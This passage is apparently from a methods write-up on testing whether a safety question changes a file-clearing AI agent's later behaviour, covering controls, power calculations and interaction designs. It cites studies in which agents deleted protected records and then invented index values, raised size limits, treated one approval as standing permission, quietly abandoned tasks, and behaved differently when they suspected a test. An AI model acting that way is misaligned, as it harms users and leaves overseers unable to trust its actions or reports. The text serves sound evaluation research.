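The safety question is "Does your next action stay within what the user allowed?" A neutral question could be "Does the last directory listing contain more than twenty files?" Several neutral questions would be better than one, since this one might make the agent look at the listing again.

The total effect is the difference between the run with the kept answer and the untouched run. Comparing the run with the neutral question to the untouched run shows how much of that effect comes from interrupting the agent and making it answer a question. Comparing the run with the kept answer to the run with the neutral question shows how much the safety content adds.

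Comparing the agent's behavior after a fixed Yes with its behavior after a fixed No isolates the effect of the answer, as in Armstrong's experiment. If the agent is more cautious after both than after the neutral question, the safety question has an effect regardless of the answer.

When the agent answers in one word and writes no reasoning, its own Yes and an inserted Yes produce exactly the same context. So for each saved state and any class of later actions S,

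P(S | kept answer) = q × P(S | fixed Yes) + (1 − q) × P(S | fixed No)

where q is the probability that the agent answers Yes. Suppose that q is 0.95, and that the agent later abandons the job in 5% of runs after a Yes and 25% after a No. The rate with its own answer kept should then be 6%. If the measured rate is clearly different from 6%, something besides the visible answer is affecting the agent, such as stored reasoning.

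### Testing the harness itself

In the side-branch condition, the main agent reads the same text as in the untouched condition, so the two sets of runs should differ only by chance. A larger difference would point to a fault in the harness, such as letting the copy change a file or writing the question to a log that the agent later opened. The researcher can also check that the two prompts at step 12 are identical.

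This is a version of the null test that Kaplan (2026) borrows from laboratory measurement in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The test checks that an instrument shows no difference between two samples of the same thing. Kaplan also asks researchers who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed. With 1,060 runs in each condition and a refusal rate of 5%, a study that found no difference could still have missed a true difference of up to about 1.9 percentage points in either direction.

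The opposite test adds a change that should certainly have an effect, such as an instruction not to delete anything else without asking. If the experiment can't detect even that effect, its other null results are little evidence that an effect is absent.

### Adding a verdict

To study verdicts, the researcher would save the run slightly later, when the agent has proposed a deletion but the harness hasn't run it. The harness then denies the command and gives a reason. A denial leaves the files in place, and the agent might react only to that, so the researcher would compare this run with one in which the same command fails for a technical reason, such as a busy disk. For approvals, the researcher would compare a run in which the agent is told that a check approved the command with one in which the command is approved silently.

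The most useful test would be to deny a deletion the user clearly wanted, then compare how often the agent skips other permitted folders after the denial and after a technical failure.

### What to count

The researcher should first list the actions the check is meant to affect. For the file-clearing agent, these are deletions outside the folders the user named. The check shouldn't affect actions such as deleting the permitted logs or renaming photos when the user later asks for that.

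Unrelated actions need measuring because an agent can extend permission for one action to very different ones, as *The Memory Trap* (2026) shows. In one of its examples, a user approved a deletion and told the agent it didn't need to check. The agent saved a note that this user doesn't want to confirm actions. In the paper's examples of later high-stakes tasks, agents took the unsafe action in all ten runs with such a note and never without one. These are selected examples. The notes were also general statements about the user, so a bare "Yes" at step 12 should have a much weaker effect.

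Five outcomes cover most of what an operator would want to know:

- **Task success.** Software can check whether the permitted files are gone and the disk has enough space.
- **Actions beyond permission.** These need checks on file contents and settings as well as file names. Some of Lee's agents deleted protected records and then put back index entries with invented values, and others raised the size limit.
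- **Refusals.** These include abandoning part of the job without saying so.
- **Requests for clarification.** Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. A safety question might increase only the requests for permission.
- **Mentions of being tested.** *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such mentions as a lower bound on how often models suspect a test.

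Researchers shouldn't replace these observations with questions about what the agent would do. All ten models in Pochampally's study paused to ask the user less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

The task also has to be one where the check could change the agent's behaviour. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped in 76 scenarios when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but overstepped in 17.1% of them without that statement. If the user's request already lists every forbidden folder, a safety question will probably seem to have no effect. Lee's software-release task had the opposite problem for the open-weight models,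 which broke the rule in 97.9% of runs without user messages.

### Does the effect fade?

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that instructions lose influence as a session grows, even though they remain in the context. This is an engineering observation about instructions, and a safety check consisting of a question and an answer may behave differently. The researcher could test this by measuring each outcome at, for example, 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps after the check.

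A researcher could send every agent, including those that have stopped, the same new request after a randomly chosen number of steps. Comparing only what agents do at step 62 would be misleading, because if the check makes some agents quit at step 14, the runs that reach step 62 are no longer a random sample. Runs without the check need the same request after the same numbers of steps, because a longer context can change refusal rates by itself.

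An effect at step 62 could come from the question at step 30 or from what the agent wrote after reading it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes a later choice. To separate the two sources, the researcher could remove the question and answer from step 30 in half of the runs and keep everything the agent wrote afterwards.

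*Thought Branches* used a similar method on 40 multiple-choice problems. A model reasoned about each problem after reading a hint that favoured a wrong answer. The researchers then copied parts of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue each part 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. If agents behave similarly, deleting an old safety question won't fully undo its effect.

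### When a check changes the response to something later

A check might have no effect by itself but change how the agent reacts to a later warning or temptation. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design for this kind of problem in 1949. Researchers randomly divide people into four groups. One group gets a questionnaire and a treatment, one gets only the questionnaire, one gets only the treatment, and one gets neither.

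*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from Norwegian schools, where Kvalem and colleagues trained students to teach their peers about sex. The table shows the share of sexually experienced students who, six months later, had used a condom the last time they had sex.

| | Answered the questionnaire first | No questionnaire |
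|---|---|---|
| Trained | 70% | 43% |
| Not trained | 51% | 52% |

An ordinary trial, in which everyone answers the questionnaire first, would have found that training raised condom use by 19 points. Without the questionnaire, trained students used condoms 9 points less often than untrained students. The difference between those two effects, about 28 points, is the interaction. This estimate is uncertain because some of the groups were small and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after a year. McCambridge and colleagues found only ten suitable studies of this kind and little evidence of interactions overall.

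For the file-clearing agent, the two factors could be the question at step 12 and a warning about suspicious files at step 30. Suppose the agent refuses the rest of the job in 4% of runs with neither, 5% with only the question, 6% with only the warning and 20% with both. The warning adds 2 points without the question and 15 points with it, so the interaction is 13 points. An experiment without the warning would have shown that the question raised refusals by only 1 point.

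The drawback is that this design needs more runs. Detecting an interaction takes roughly twice as many runs per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and there are four groups instead of two.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent refuses in 5% of untouched runs, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 8%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of independent runs in each condition is

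n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.08 − 0.05)²

which comes to about 1,060. The 1.96 sets the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection. The five conditions need about 6,400 runs, because the fixed Yes and the fixed No each need a full group.

Runs that all start from one saved state are good evidence of what the check does in that state, but not in clean-up jobs generally, because they share the same folders, request and history. A researcher who pooled runs from ten tasks and treated each run as independent evidence would be too confident. Miller found that correcting for groups of related questions made the margin of error in one benchmark about three times as large.

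In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in agents' results came from differences between tasks. On a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the share ranged from 30% to 77%, depending on the model and the difficulty level. Using every saved state in every condition helps keep differences in task difficulty from skewing the comparison. But the check's effect can still vary from task to task, and more runs of the same task won't reduce that uncertainty.

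Miller's formula for paired comparisons shows the consequence. Suppose the average rise in refusals is 3 points, but the true rise varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,078 | 1,078 |
| 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| 100 | 33 | 3,300 |

Even with unlimited runs per task, the researcher would need at least 22 tasks. Ten runs on each of 128 tasks seems a sensible compromise, since building a thousand realistic servers would be expensive.

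### What could go wrong

Five outcomes, five comparisons and four distances make 100 tests. If the check had no effect, about five would still be significant at the 5% level. The researcher should name the main comparisons in advance and correct for the rest. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes Holm's correction, in which the smallest of five p-values must be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on. Detecting the same rise in refusals at the 0.01 level takes about 1,570 independent runs per condition.

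The wording of the safety question could also affect the result. Pochampally put the same decisions to models in five equivalent formats and measured how much the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied across them. Claude Opus 4.8 varied least, by 4.2 points, and GPT-OSS-20B varied most, by 52.5. Testing only one version of the safety question would reveal little about safety questions in general, so the researcher should spread the runs over several versions and report how much the results differ.

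The agent may also recognise the task as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that this may be unavoidable for tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A disk clean-up is at least an ordinary job. Suspicion would cancel out of the comparison if it were equally common in all conditions and didn't change the check's effect, but the safety question could itself make the agent more suspicious.

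The evidence on how suspicion of being tested affects behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of other episodes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little effect on their answers. The researcher could run the experiment on both an obviously artificial server and a copy of a real one to see whether the check's effect differs between them.

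Models can also change during the experiment. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names, and cites a study that found ChatGPT-5 behaved very differently two months apart. If the researcher ran all the untouched runs in March and all the checked runs in May, the effect of an update could be mistaken for contamination. Running the conditions in random order over the same days avoids this, and repeating the untouched condition at the end would help reveal a change.

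A result also applies only to the harness that produced it. In Qu's experiments, the model Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that tends to stop and ask before continuing. A safety question might have little effect in OpenHands and a large effect in Claude Code, so an operator should run the experiment in the harness it uses.
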